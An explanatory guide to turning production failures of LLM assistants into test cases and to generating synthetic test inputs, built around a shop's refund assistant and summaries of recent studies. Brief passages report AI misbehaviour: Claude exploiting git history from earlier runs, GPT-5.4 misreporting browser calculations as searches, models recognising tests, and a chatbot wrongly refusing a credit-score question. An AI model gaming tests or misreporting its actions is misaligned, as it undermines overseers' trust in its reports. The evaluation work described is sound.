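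Code is a better grader than an LLM judge for anything it can check. In an example from hamel.dev, a test prompts an assistant to create a contact, then checks that the database has exactly one matching record, without any labelling. hamel.dev estimates that an LLM judge needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance. The shop can check the database with code and use a judge only for what the reply promises. Anthropic suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information for a verdict.

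A check written in code can also be too strict. A search for "14 days" would reject a reply that says "two weeks". Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench, partly because a grader rejected the answer 96.12 when the listed answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after this and other faults were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive setup around it.

The two guides differ on partial credit. Anthropic recommends it because a support assistant that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails at once. The hamel.dev guide recommends pass or fail instead of a scale, because annotators use the middle of a scale inconsistently, and suggests separate pass-or-fail checks for the parts of a task. Separate checks give the shop most of the benefit of partial credit, since it can see which of the three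 conditions a reply met and still pass the case only if the reply met all of them.

### Checking the case before trusting it

Anthropic recommends writing a *reference solution*, a known correct output that passes every grader. For the shop, this is a polite refusal that states the 14-day window, plus an unchanged database. If the graders reject this solution, the test case is broken. The team should also check that the graders reject the original bad reply.

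Such checks catch mistakes that even specialists make. The evaluation organisation METR found tasks in one of its benchmarks that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. According to Anthropic, a task that a leading model fails in all of 100 attempts is usually broken. A test case is also suspect if the assistant version that produced the original failure now passes every run, because editing may have removed what caused the failure.

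### Rebuilding the environment for an agent

If the shop's assistant can process refunds itself, the case needs a test copy of the order database and a payment tool that moves no real money. Every run must also start from the same state. Suppose the assistant wrongly refunds the trainers in the first run and nobody resets the database. In the second run, it sees that the order is already marked as refunded, declines to refund it again, and passes for the wrong reason. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude similarly gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the git history (the record of code changes) from earlier runs.

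Anthropic generally advises grading what an agent produced instead of the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches the test's designers didn't expect. On one flight-booking problem, Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test as written after finding a policy loophole that gave the user a better result. A shop might not want its assistant to find loopholes in its refund policy, so the pass rule should cover that. Some steps also matter in themselves. Anthropic's refund example requires the assistant to verify the customer's identity, since sending the right amount to an impostor would be a serious failure.

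Outside tools, such as a courier's website, are harder to rebuild. The team can replay the recorded results, but only while the assistant makes the same calls as before. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. A second model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one.

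At first, the second model failed to identify the simulation only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The failure rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. A better detector might still find differences, but the experiment shows that the saved state makes a rerun much more realistic.

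### The exact failure and its general form

The team could store the exact failure, a request to return trainers on day 20, or its general form, any refund request after the window has closed. The exact case is the surest way to notice if this failure comes back, but the system could pass it after a narrow fix, such as a new prompt line about 20-day-old orders. A group of cases covering days 15, 20 and 45, with different goods and wordings, is harder to pass without fixing the general problem. The group takes more work to write, though, and variants that a language model writes may lack whatever triggered the original failure. The team can keep the exact case and add a few variants.

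*Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) describes another safeguard against overly narrow fixes. At Adobe, experts label a sample of production conversations. Any team may use the larger part during development, but a smaller holdout set is reserved for the final test before a launch. Adobe adds new conversations to both sets every quarter.

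### A counterpart for every case

An assistant that refuses every refund would pass all the late-refund cases, so each one needs a counterpart in which the assistant should grant the refund, such as a request to return the same trainers on day 10. With equal numbers of both, an assistant that always refuses would score 50%.

When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. A set made up only of questions that need a search can lead developers to build an assistant that searches for almost everything. The team still needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests to find the right balance.

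### Duplicates and the record of origin

Before adding the case, the team checks whether the set already covers the same fault. If 10 of 60 cases fail because of one outdated page, deleting that page raises the score by 17 percentage points, so a small repair looks like a large improvement. Embeddings can find likely duplicates, but a person should decide which to remove, because an automatic filter could easily delete the day-10 counterpart.

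A duplicate still contains useful information, because it shows that the failure happened again. The team can add it to a count in the existing case's record. The finished case might look like this:

| Part | What the shop stores |
|---|---|
| Input | The customer's question, with the name and order number changed |
| State | An order that arrived 20 days before the run, and both policy pages |
| Pass rule | No offer of a refund, a 14-day window in the reply, no refund in the database |
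| Graders | Code for the database, an LLM judge for the reply |
| Reference solution | A refusal that gives the 14-day window |
| Counterpart | The same order on day 10 |
| Failure rate when added | 9 of 30 runs |
| Origin | A complaint, with its date, the assistant's version and a link to the restricted trace |

The origin entry should record whether the trace came from a complaint, a split verdict, an outlier search or the random sample. Without this information, nobody can later tell which methods find useful cases.

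### Keeping a failure open until the repair holds

Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, proposes a system called PSA-Eval that treats each failure as an open record. The record holds the question, reply, language, topic, the kind of boundary the reply crossed, test batch, run, score, risk level, review result and current status. Each failure goes through four steps:

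1. Mark. The team records the failure and the configuration that produced it.
2. Patch. It makes the smallest repair it can, such as changing one line of the prompt, and links the repair to the failure.
3. Regress. It reruns the failure along with similar questions and the same question in other languages.
4. Close. It closes the record after three consecutive batches in which the failure doesn't return and the repair causes no related failures.

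Meng describes the number three as a practical compromise. If a question fails 30% of the time, an unrepaired system still has a 34% chance of passing it three times in a row, so three passes are weak evidence of a repair. Asking the question in three languages in each of three batches gives nine runs and lowers that chance to 4%, but only if the fault is equally common in every language.

Meng tried the scoring part on a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution. The receptionist answered the same 27 questions in each of Mandarin, Cantonese and English, and an LLM judge scored each of the 81 answers out of 24. The average was 23.15, but scores differed between languages for 14 of the 27 questions, by at least 3 points for five of them and by 9 for one. The judge put three of the four answers that scored below 20 in its best risk category. It also gave all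 81 answers full marks for consistency between languages, because it was given only one language at a time.

The pilot shows how an average can hide weak answers and why a judge needs access to everything it compares. It is less informative about the receptionist, because some of the differences may be ordinary variation between answers and no one had systematically checked the judge's scores. Meng also hasn't tested the repair steps yet, so it is unknown whether they reduce repeat failures.

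### Deciding which failures to convert first

A team that reads enough traces will find more failures than it can turn into tests. Adobe has an assistant that helps marketers use its software, and Maharaj and colleagues sort the assistant's errors into three levels. A Severity 0 error looks right but is wrong. A Severity 1 error looks wrong, and the user can't get a correct answer by rephrasing. A Severity 2 error also looks wrong, but rephrasing solves it. Adobe aims to keep Severity 0 errors below 5%.

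Whether an answer "looks wrong" depends on who is looking, so Adobe has annotators answer a series of narrower questions in a decision tree, which leads to a severity level, instead of choosing the level directly. An expert settles disagreements. The ranking is a useful supplement to user complaints because it gives top priority to errors that users can't notice, such as the shop's return-postage mistake, which would be Severity 0.

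But the levels describe only whether users notice an error and can get past it, so the shop should estimate the harm separately. The table's frequencies would come from random traces and its costs from rough guesses.

| Failure | Times a month | Cost each time | Monthly cost | Adobe's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer wrongly pays return postage | 1,500 | $6 | $9,000 | 0 |
| Assistant shows another customer's address | 1 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 2 |
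| Refund promised after day 14 | 60 | $50 | $3,000 | 0 |
| Wrong delivery date | 500 | $3 | $1,500 | 0 |

The address leak gets the lowest level if the customer can see the mistake and ask again, yet it costs nearly as much as the postage mistake. The order of repairs should also depend on effort. The late refund is only third by monthly cost, but the shop should fix it first because deleting a page takes minutes. hamel.dev suggests reporting separate pass rates for failures serious enough to block a release and failures the team can tolerate.

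### When a fix needs no new case

SQLite's developers add tests for every reported bug. The advice on hamel.dev is to be more selective with language models, because their tests can cost far more to run and maintain than ordinary software tests. If users want short replies but the prompt doesn't specify this, the team should change the prompt and see whether the problem persists before writing a test. If a tracking link is missing because the product lacks that feature, building it may be enough without a test.

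A simple code check is usually worth adding anyway. For the late refund, a few lines of code could confirm that the index contains only one current refund policy. An LLM judge makes more sense for failures that remain after the obvious fixes and that the team expects to work on repeatedly.

### Why results often lead to no change

A failing test case doesn't guarantee a fix. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models for *Results-Actionability Gap*. Seventeen had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One asked, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" (Groundedness is how well the documents the system retrieved support its reply.) The best answer colleagues gave was that they would watch for trends.

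The researchers identify two main causes. Some results are too vague. For example, one tester found a chatbot patronising, and the team couldn't tell whether to change its tone, persona or reply length. Other results are specific but hard to trace, because the prompt, the search, the model and its settings all affect the answer. When problems are found late, teams may also launch anyway and never return to them.

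A case built from a real failure helps with the first cause because it contains the bad reply and the reason it was wrong. For the second, van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. The shop can do this by removing the old policy page from its frozen case, keeping everything else the same, and running the case nine times. If the failure disappears, the page was almost certainly part of the cause. If it persists, the team restores the page and tries changing the prompt.

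The researchers also advise teams to decide during design how they will detect each likely failure and what they could adjust in response, and to keep a shared log of what they learn. They didn't test these remedies, which come from the interviews and related work. The study also relied on participants' own accounts of what they did, and recruiting through professional networks may have favoured people already interested in evaluation.

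### OpenAI's production evaluations

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test set of difficult production conversations in which earlier models gave less than ideal answers. The set resembles the shop's collection of converted failures, and OpenAI warns that error rates on the set don't represent ordinary traffic. To find failures, OpenAI also has models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

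The second kind of test estimates how often a new model will misbehave. Williams and colleagues call it *deployment simulation*:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use LLM judges to count the known kinds.
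5. After release, make the same measurements on real traffic and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the estimates may not hold for those.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) examines how the rate of each type of misbehaviour changed between releases. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons, against 7 of 13 for the set of difficult conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or as 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the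 same as for the previous model, though it was better for the categories that changed substantially.

Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents the result as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the test setup and the production system. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A shop can get similar errors if it saves a customer's messages carefully but then runs them with different tools or settings.

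Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When asked to tell tests from ordinary use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of the conversations from each traditional test.

The shop could copy the method on a small scale by replaying 1,000 random conversations before releasing a new version and grading the replies. If the failure rate had risen from 4% to 6%, it would expect about 60 failures instead of 40. The sample would still miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its own method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so a leak of another customer's address needs its own test, even if it rarely happens.

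## Generating test inputs with a language model

A language model can write test inputs when a team needs ones that no customer has sent. For example, the shop may be about to let its assistant handle loyalty points, a feature with no traffic yet. Or the assistant may have shown a customer someone else's address once last month, and one trace isn't enough to work out what triggers the fault. Or the team may already have the late request to return trainers and want to know whether the assistant also gives late refunds on coats. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, recommend synthetic inputs when there is too little traffic to review and when a known failure rarely appears in real data. hamel.dev also suggests writing queries that deliberately strain the prompt's rules if a random sample of traces turns up few problems.

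Developers were using language models to generate test inputs before ChatGPT existed. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool in which a language model takes a few existing tests and writes dozens of similar ones. AdaTest runs them on the system under test and shows a person the most likely failures. The person keeps the valid ones, which become examples for the next round. One user testing a sentiment classifier moved in steps from "This is not good", which it got right, to "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which it rated as positive with 94% confidence. Experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with an earlier template-based tool. Later in 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had models write whole evaluation sets, which became known as model-written evaluations, to test for model behaviours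 such as the tendency to agree with users.

### From dimensions to queries

The simplest method is to ask a model for test questions. In an early guide, which Willison quotes in *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, Husain asked GPT-4 to write 50 instructions that an estate agent might give an assistant for creating contacts. That prompt at least names a task; according to Husain and Shankar, simply asking for test queries produces generic, repetitive ones.

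They recommend deciding first how the inputs should differ. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, turned the method into instructions that a coding agent can follow. The shop could apply it to refunds like this:

1. Choose dimensions. A *dimension* is one way in which queries vary. The advice is to start with three, and to pick them where the team expects failures.
2. Write 20 combinations by hand, each with one value from every dimension. Somebody who knows the customers should check that the combinations are realistic.
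3. Extend the list with a model. The team can list every possible combination and have a model remove those that make no sense, or have the model propose combinations itself. The first way includes rare combinations. The second is better when most combinations are impossible, but it tends to produce ordinary ones.
4. Turn each combination into a query, using a separate prompt. Models repeat their phrasing more when they write the combinations and the queries together.
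5. Filter. The team discards queries that sound unnatural, don't match their combination or nearly duplicate another query.
6. Run the remaining queries through the whole system, save the traces and review them like real ones.

| Dimension | Values for the shop |
|---|---|
| Days since delivery | 10, 14, 15, 20, 45 |
| Purchase | Single item, discounted bundle, sale item, present from someone else, item partly paid for with a gift card |
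| How the customer asks | Gives the delivery date, leaves it out, quotes the old 30-day rule, mentions two orders |

These values give 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 combinations. Given day 20, a gift card and the old rule, a model might write, "hi, got a coat from you about 3 weeks ago, paid some of it with a gift card. it says 30 days on your site so can i get my money back?"

The query needs a matching order in the test database before it can be used as a test case. The number of days determines whether the customer should get a refund, so the pass rule is easy to write. The 40 combinations with day 10 or day 14 are counterparts to the 60 late ones.

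If 100 runs are too expensive, the team can use *pairwise testing*, a method from software engineering that covers every pair of values at least once. The first two dimensions alone have 25 pairs, and 25 well-chosen combinations can cover every pair in the table. They would include late requests involving a gift card, but might miss a failure that occurs only when the customer also quotes the old rule.

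Results on generated inputs don't measure how common a failure is in real use, as Husain and Shankar point out. Suppose the assistant gives late refunds only to customers who quote the old rule. It would fail 15 of the 60 combinations with a late request, or 25%. If only 2% of real customers with late requests quote that rule, the assistant would fail on only 2% of real late requests.

The method also requires someone who can recognise a realistic query. hamel.dev warns against relying on synthetic inputs for specialised documents such as legal filings and medical records, where models miss important details. Even a retailer's generated queries can differ from what its customers write, so the team should compare them as soon as it has real ones.

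### How much structure to use

DataMorgana, a tool that Filice, Karnin and colleagues (2025) present in *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana*, writes questions about a collection of documents. For each question, it picks a type of user and several features of the question, such as whether it is a full sentence or a few search keywords. To measure how much variety these choices add, the researchers compared DataMorgana with giving the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one fixed prompt and a different document each time.

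Each method generated 2,019 questions about coronavirus research. The researchers replaced the first five words of each question with their parts of speech and counted the distinct patterns. The fixed prompt produced 573 patterns and DataMorgana produced 1,248. With the fixed prompt, 92% of the questions shared a four-word phrase with another question, compared with 37% for DataMorgana.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the question features. Without the user types, 40% of the questions shared a phrase with another, but without the question features, 91% did. The comparison was somewhat biased toward the question features, since DataMorgana had four dimensions for questions and only one for users. Still, it suggests the shop should vary how customers ask before it invents personas for them. *LiveRAG* (2025), a later set of questions made with DataMorgana, used eight dimensions, with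 a value picked at random from each.

Too much structure can also make the model unnecessary. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) tested models that write faulty requests to check whether software handles them properly. When the prompt listed the exact faults to try on each part of the software, three models wrote functionally identical tests, which a simple template could have produced. When the prompt gave general rules and a few examples instead, the models could generate faults that the developer hadn't thought of. The shop's table similarly fixes the days and the purchase but lets the model invent the customer's circumstances.

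A team can also generate tests from its own prompt. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that extracts the rules from a prompt and writes tests for each rule and for its opposite. If the shop's rule is "never offer a refund after day 14", the opposite is "offer a refund after day 14". A test for the opposite rule needs an input that might lead the assistant to break the real one, such as a refund request from a customer who was in hospital until day 16.

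The researchers tested PromptPex on 22 prompts and four models. On every model, its tests led to more rule-breaking replies than tests from a carefully written general prompt, and tests of the opposite rules led to the most. But the LLM judge saw only the prompt and the reply, not the input, so it could check a reply's format but not whether the customer's order arrived 10 or 20 days ago. PromptPex also doesn't cover multi-turn conversations, so the shop would have to adapt the idea.

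### What practitioners told Lee and Kahng

A team that has found a failure can generate variants of it and use them to test a fix. Lee and Kahng built a system for this and presented it at CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction. They call the method *data-prompt co-evolution* because the test set and the prompt change together.

They first interviewed five practitioners, whose products included banking chatbots and a tool for summarising calls. The practitioners mostly changed the prompt when something went wrong, because that was faster and cheaper than training the model further. One had spent two months adjusting prompts before settling for the accuracy the team had reached.

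Teams often kept their tests as just a list in a shared document. Some sorted them into easy, medium and hard. Teams with public chatbots included irrelevant questions, since users "try anything", and some tested for things a particular client had banned, such as mentioning competitors' products.

The practitioners usually judged a change by looking at a few replies and relying on intuition. At one company, three developers tried about 100 queries in sessions of an hour or two and kept the prompt if the results looked good. Formal measurement was too slow for everyday use, and one practitioner could get human reviews only about once a month. Five interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, but they explain why Lee and Kahng wanted each quick fix to produce a test.

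### The co-evolution loop

Lee and Kahng explain the loop with a bank's chatbot that should answer only questions about finance.

1. Hard inputs. A model reads the current prompt and writes inputs that the prompt doesn't clearly cover. One asks how to manage a credit score while preparing job applications. The chatbot refuses because it considers this a question about employment, and the developer marks the refusal as incorrect.
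2. Human rationale. The developer explains what was wrong or chooses from two explanations suggested by a model. Here, the rationale is that the chatbot should answer questions about credit scores even if they mention a job.
3. Similar cases. A model writes three more inputs that keep the trigger named in the rationale and the style of the original. The developer labels the chatbot's replies. If all three are wrong, the rationale probably describes a general problem. Otherwise the developer can make it more specific.
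4. Prompt revision. A model suggests a new line for the prompt, and the developer accepts, edits or replaces it.
5. Retest. The system adds the original input and the similar ones to the test set, then runs the new prompt on every stored case. An LLM judge grades the replies, using the developer's earlier labels as examples, and the developer can overrule it. A table shows the old and new replies side by side.

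The third step is the main difference between this process and editing a prompt after each complaint. If the shop's developer thinks the late refund happened because the item was shoes, testing late requests about coats and lamps will quickly show that this explanation is too narrow.

The similar cases don't include counterparts, though, because the instructions tell the model to reproduce the failure "without widening scope". It would write more late refund requests and none on day 10, so the shop would have to add day-10 requests itself to catch a prompt that overcorrects. After Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a sentiment classifier to stop rating neutral statements about immigration as negative, for example, it often rated strongly negative ones as neutral.

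### The simulation

Lee and Kahng first tested the loop with simulated moderators instead of people. The task was to moderate comments on a student forum and restaurant reviews, and they wrote four moderators with fixed rules for each. One rejected all profanity and insults, for example, while another allowed slang and a harsh tone but rejected threats and extreme hate speech. A language model classified each comment by features such as its severity and target, with 89% accuracy, and the rules determined the right decision from those features.

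An input counted as a valid failure if the system under test made a different decision from the simulated moderator. Valid failures made up 63.5% of the inputs from the co-evolution system, 49.7% of those from a model asked for adversarial inputs (ones meant to make the system fail), and 3.1% of those from a model asked for typical user inputs.

The researchers also measured what they call coverage, the share of inputs that caused a failure under at least one of the four moderators' rules. Coverage was 91.7% for their system and 67.7% for adversarial generation. Lee and Kahng interpret high coverage as a sign that the inputs fall in grey areas where reasonable policies differ. But coverage doesn't show how varied the inputs are, since five nearly identical comments could all count.

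The researchers also tested the revised prompts on comments from real people, using 20 per domain that they had kept out of the loop. The original prompt agreed with the simulated moderators on 40.3% of them. One round of the full loop raised agreement to 50.2%, compared with 42.8% for a version without the rationale and the similar cases. In a longer run, agreement reached 59.1% after seven rounds and then levelled off. Guessing at random between the two possible decisions would average 50%, so the final prompts still performed poorly.

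### The study with 16 students

Lee and Kahng then recruited 16 university students in South Korea who often used generative AI and had some training in it. Each student wrote two moderation prompts, one with the co-evolution system and one with a basic editor, and had up to ten minutes for each. The prompts had to allow criticism but block personal attacks, slurs and serious unproven allegations. Both tools started with three test cases. In the basic editor, students could add their own cases and see the model's decisions, but had no AI help with writing cases or revising the prompt.

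| Result | Co-evolution | Basic editor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cases in the test set | 14.19 | 7.94 |
| Cases that exposed a failure | 93 of 179 (51.9%) | 23 of 86 (26.7%) |
| Categories of comment covered, out of 24 | 13.8 | 11.7 |
| Students who put examples in the prompt | 9 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Average F1 on real comments | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The students found about four times as many failing cases with the co-evolution system as with the basic editor, but the number of separate problems may not have grown as much. Each time a student explored a failure, the system generated three similar inputs, which were likely to fail for the same reason. If every failure had come with three failing variants, the 93 cases would represent only about 23 problems, the same as the number of failing cases from the basic editor. The real number is probably higher, since the sets also covered a slightly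 wider range of comments, though some students complained that the generated examples were too similar.

The F1 scores are better evidence that the prompts improved. F1 combines missed comments and false alarms into one number, and a perfect score is 1. After each task, the students labelled 20 real comments, and the researchers compared these labels with the model's decisions under each student's prompt. F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.69, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.024).

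The students labelled the comments after writing the prompt, so some of the improvement may have come from the students themselves. Working through borderline examples could have helped them settle on a clearer policy and apply it more consistently. Twelve of the 16 agreed or strongly agreed that the co-evolution system had clarified their policy decisions, compared with six for the basic editor. A clearer policy is useful to a product team too, but that is a different benefit from a prompt that carries out an existing policy more accurately.

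Each domain's test also had only 20 comments, eight of them deliberately borderline, so changing the decision on one comment can shift a student's score noticeably. The study covered only moderation, where the model chooses between two answers. The shop's assistant has to look up orders, apply a policy and write a reply, which gives it more ways to fail and makes the replies harder to grade. Ten-minute tasks can't show what happens after months of use. One student already wanted a way to hide cases whose results hadn't changed, and another worried that people would stop thinking for themselves and leave the grading to the LLM judge.

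The basic editor was a weak baseline because the students had to invent every new case. *Generate, Evaluate, Iterate* (Do, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) reports a fairer comparison. The researchers asked 24 practitioners at a large technology company to refine the instructions for an LLM judge that assessed bias or politeness, once with a tool that generated test texts and once without it. People in a pilot study had struggled to invent their own texts, so the researchers offered ten real examples for the task without the tool, and 13 of the 24 practitioners used them.

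Twenty of the 24 participants preferred the generator, mainly because it was fast and gave them varied texts. Participants also produced more test cases with it. But the resulting judges matched people's own verdicts about equally well with either method, and participants were about equally satisfied with their instructions. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, part of the advantage in Lee and Kahng's study may have arisen because the other condition included no real examples. The shop has thousands of real refund requests to start from, and neither study compared generated inputs with a set built from a product's own traffic.

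## How generated test inputs differ from what people ask

A language model can write inputs that make an assistant fail and still miss the requests people send most often. In Lee and Kahng's simulation, most of the generated inputs exposed a failure, but that doesn't mean anyone would have sent them. The shop could have 500 generated test cases with difficult refund questions about bundles and gift cards, and none for a customer who types "wheres my parcel".

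Two studies from 2026 measured how generated questions differ from users' questions on assistants that search a collection of documents (*retrieval*) before they answer. In both, testing with generated questions would have led the developers to choose a slower search method than their users needed.

### A university chatbot

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) studied a chatbot that answers questions about timetables, scholarships and paperwork at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. Kucia and Gawlik used the default interface of Gemini Notebook, a Google tool for working with documents, to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDFs. They also asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies, and collected 322 distinct questions from 89 students.

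| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| About the class schedule | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| About the academic calendar | 0% | 7.5% |
| About internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| About thesis procedures | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| No single page with the answer | 0% | 49% |
| Different pages needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share that needed one of the top three pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |

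(The last two rows count only the 165 student questions that a page could answer.)

A typical generated question asked, in a full sentence, about the administrative requirements for registering for another semester. The students wrote "Session end date?" or "Timetable?" The two sets also differed in topic, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.203 bits, about five times the divergence between the shop's 50 cases and its traffic.

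The academic calendar never appeared as a topic in the generated set, but students needed the calendar page more than any other. It answered a quarter of the questions that any page covered.

Generating more questions wouldn't have added many topics. Kucia and Gawlik drew random samples of 165 generated questions and found that a sample included 93% of the 17 topics in the full set, so the other 1,686 questions added about one topic on average. Those questions did cover more pages, because the generator kept using new documents.

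The missing topic may matter less than the 157 questions (49%) that needed live information or personal details, or were too vague to match to one document. The right response to these could be to ask what the student means, refuse, or pass the question to staff. The generated set couldn't test for such responses because every question in it came from a page that contained the answer.

The researchers measured *Hit@5* for the questions that did have a page. This is the share of those questions for which the right page was among the first five search results. They tested two search methods. *Dense* search compares the embedding of the question with the embeddings of the documents. *Hybrid* search combines this with BM25, a formula that scores documents by the exact words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. ChromaDB and Qdrant are the databases that stored the documents.

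| Search method | Hit@5, generated | Hit@5, students | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Dense, Qdrant | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

All three methods did far worse on the students' questions. On those questions, a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have matched the best method's score of 0.545, but it would have scored only 0.233 on the generated ones. But the students' questions weren't harder on every topic. "Timetable?" easily matches the main schedule page, while the generated questions about schedules were so elaborate that the search often missed that page.

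A team with only the generated questions would have picked hybrid search, which takes eight times as long as the fastest method. On the students' questions, dense search in Qdrant scored 0.545 and hybrid search scored 0.527, a difference of three questions out of 165. Kucia and Gawlik describe the ranking as inverted, but it's safer to call it a tie. Keyword matching helped with long questions but not short ones.

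The students' questions came from a survey instead of usage logs. People may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot, which could exaggerate the difference in length. The 89 students also contributed several questions each, so the 322 questions aren't fully independent. And one tool's default settings don't represent the best a generator can do. A team could have told the generator to cover the academic calendar, if it had known that students would ask about it.

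### The Danish encyclopedia

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the Danish National Encyclopedia's assistant, with access to its production logs. The assistant searches about 240,000 articles and declines to answer if it finds nothing relevant. They asked whether it should use *query rewriting*, in which a language model changes the user's query before the search. The model can add related terms, or it can write an imaginary answer that is used to find similar documents. The second method, HyDE, found documents more often than any other, but a reply took 96 seconds on average, compared with 37 for hybrid search on the original query.

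The researchers tested five search methods on four sets of 1,000 queries:

- Real queries from the logs, such as "Human anatomy" (in Danish, like the rest).
- Raw synthetic queries that GPT-5.2 wrote from articles. One asks for a yes or no, with a brief reason, on whether impressionism differed fundamentally from earlier European painting.
- Keyword versions of the synthetic queries, which GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened to phrases such as "impressionism French painting 19th-century style".
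- Conversational versions, which the same model turned into natural questions.

Their headline result is that over 90% of synthetic queries appeared to need rewriting, compared with only 27.8% of real queries. The two figures don't seem to measure the same thing, because the 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search found no documents. By that measure, the synthetic sets ranged from about 21% to 38%, so one of them needed rewriting less often than the real queries.

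Other comparisons in the study still show synthetic queries exaggerating the need for rewriting. HyDE found documents for 14.2 percentage points more of the real queries than hybrid search did, and for 32.9 points more of the keyword versions. Among queries where the choice of method made a large difference to the reply, a method with rewriting was best for 52% of the real ones and for 63% to 78% of the synthetic ones, depending on the set.

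The keyword versions are the most informative because they averaged 6.5 words, close to the real queries' 7.0. Shortening the queries didn't solve the problem, so length probably wasn't the cause. People who use an encyclopedia tend to name the thing they want to read about, and that name is often an article's title. The keyword versions described a subject with several general terms, which matched the articles less directly. They also varied less in length. Nearly 9% of the real queries were a single word and 6.6% had at least 16 words, while almost none of the keyword versions were that short or that long.

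The researchers built a version of the product that tries hybrid search first and rewrites the query only if the search finds nothing. On real queries, its replies scored 4.08 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.94 for a version that always used HyDE, and it took about a third less time. Always using HyDE scored higher on the raw synthetic queries and the keyword versions, so a team that tested only on those would have rejected the version that did better on real queries.

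An LLM judge assigned the quality scores. Three people also scored 100 of the replies, and their scores correlated moderately to strongly with the judge's (0.59 to 0.78, depending on the criterion). The researchers gave the lowest score to every query for which the search found no documents, so the results favour methods that find something. The counts of queries with and without documents don't depend on the judge, but they don't show whether the documents were the right ones.

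The two studies got different results from keyword matching. In Warsaw it did not help with short questions. In Denmark it raised the share of real queries with documents from 62.6% to 72.2%, because short queries there often contained the name of an article. Knowing that people write short queries is therefore not enough to choose a search method. The shop would have to look at what its own customers type, which might be a product name in one message and "refund??" in the next.

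### Ranking systems with synthetic questions

A team may not need an accurate score if the synthetic set ranks the options correctly. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested whether synthetic sets do this, using four document collections, two from the software company Pega. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching documents before answering.) For each collection, they had about 100 questions from people and 100 that GPT-4o wrote from the documents.

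They first ranked four search settings, which differed mainly in how many passages the system gave the language model. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average tau was between 0.67 and 0.84 on three measures of how closely an answer matched the reference answer, so the synthetic questions were a reasonable guide to these settings.

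They then kept the search fixed and ranked five language models. This time the rankings often disagreed, and on some measures they were partly reversed. The researchers suspect that the synthetic questions were too simple and specific to distinguish the models well, and that GPT-4o had an advantage on questions it had written. They didn't test for statistical significance because each ranking had only four or five systems.

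The good result on search settings doesn't contradict the Warsaw study. Van Elburg and colleagues compared very different settings, such as one passage and ten, and on most collections more passages gave better answers whoever wrote the questions. Kucia and Gawlik compared methods that performed almost equally for students. A synthetic set can probably identify a setting that is much worse, but it's a poor basis for choosing between options that perform similarly.

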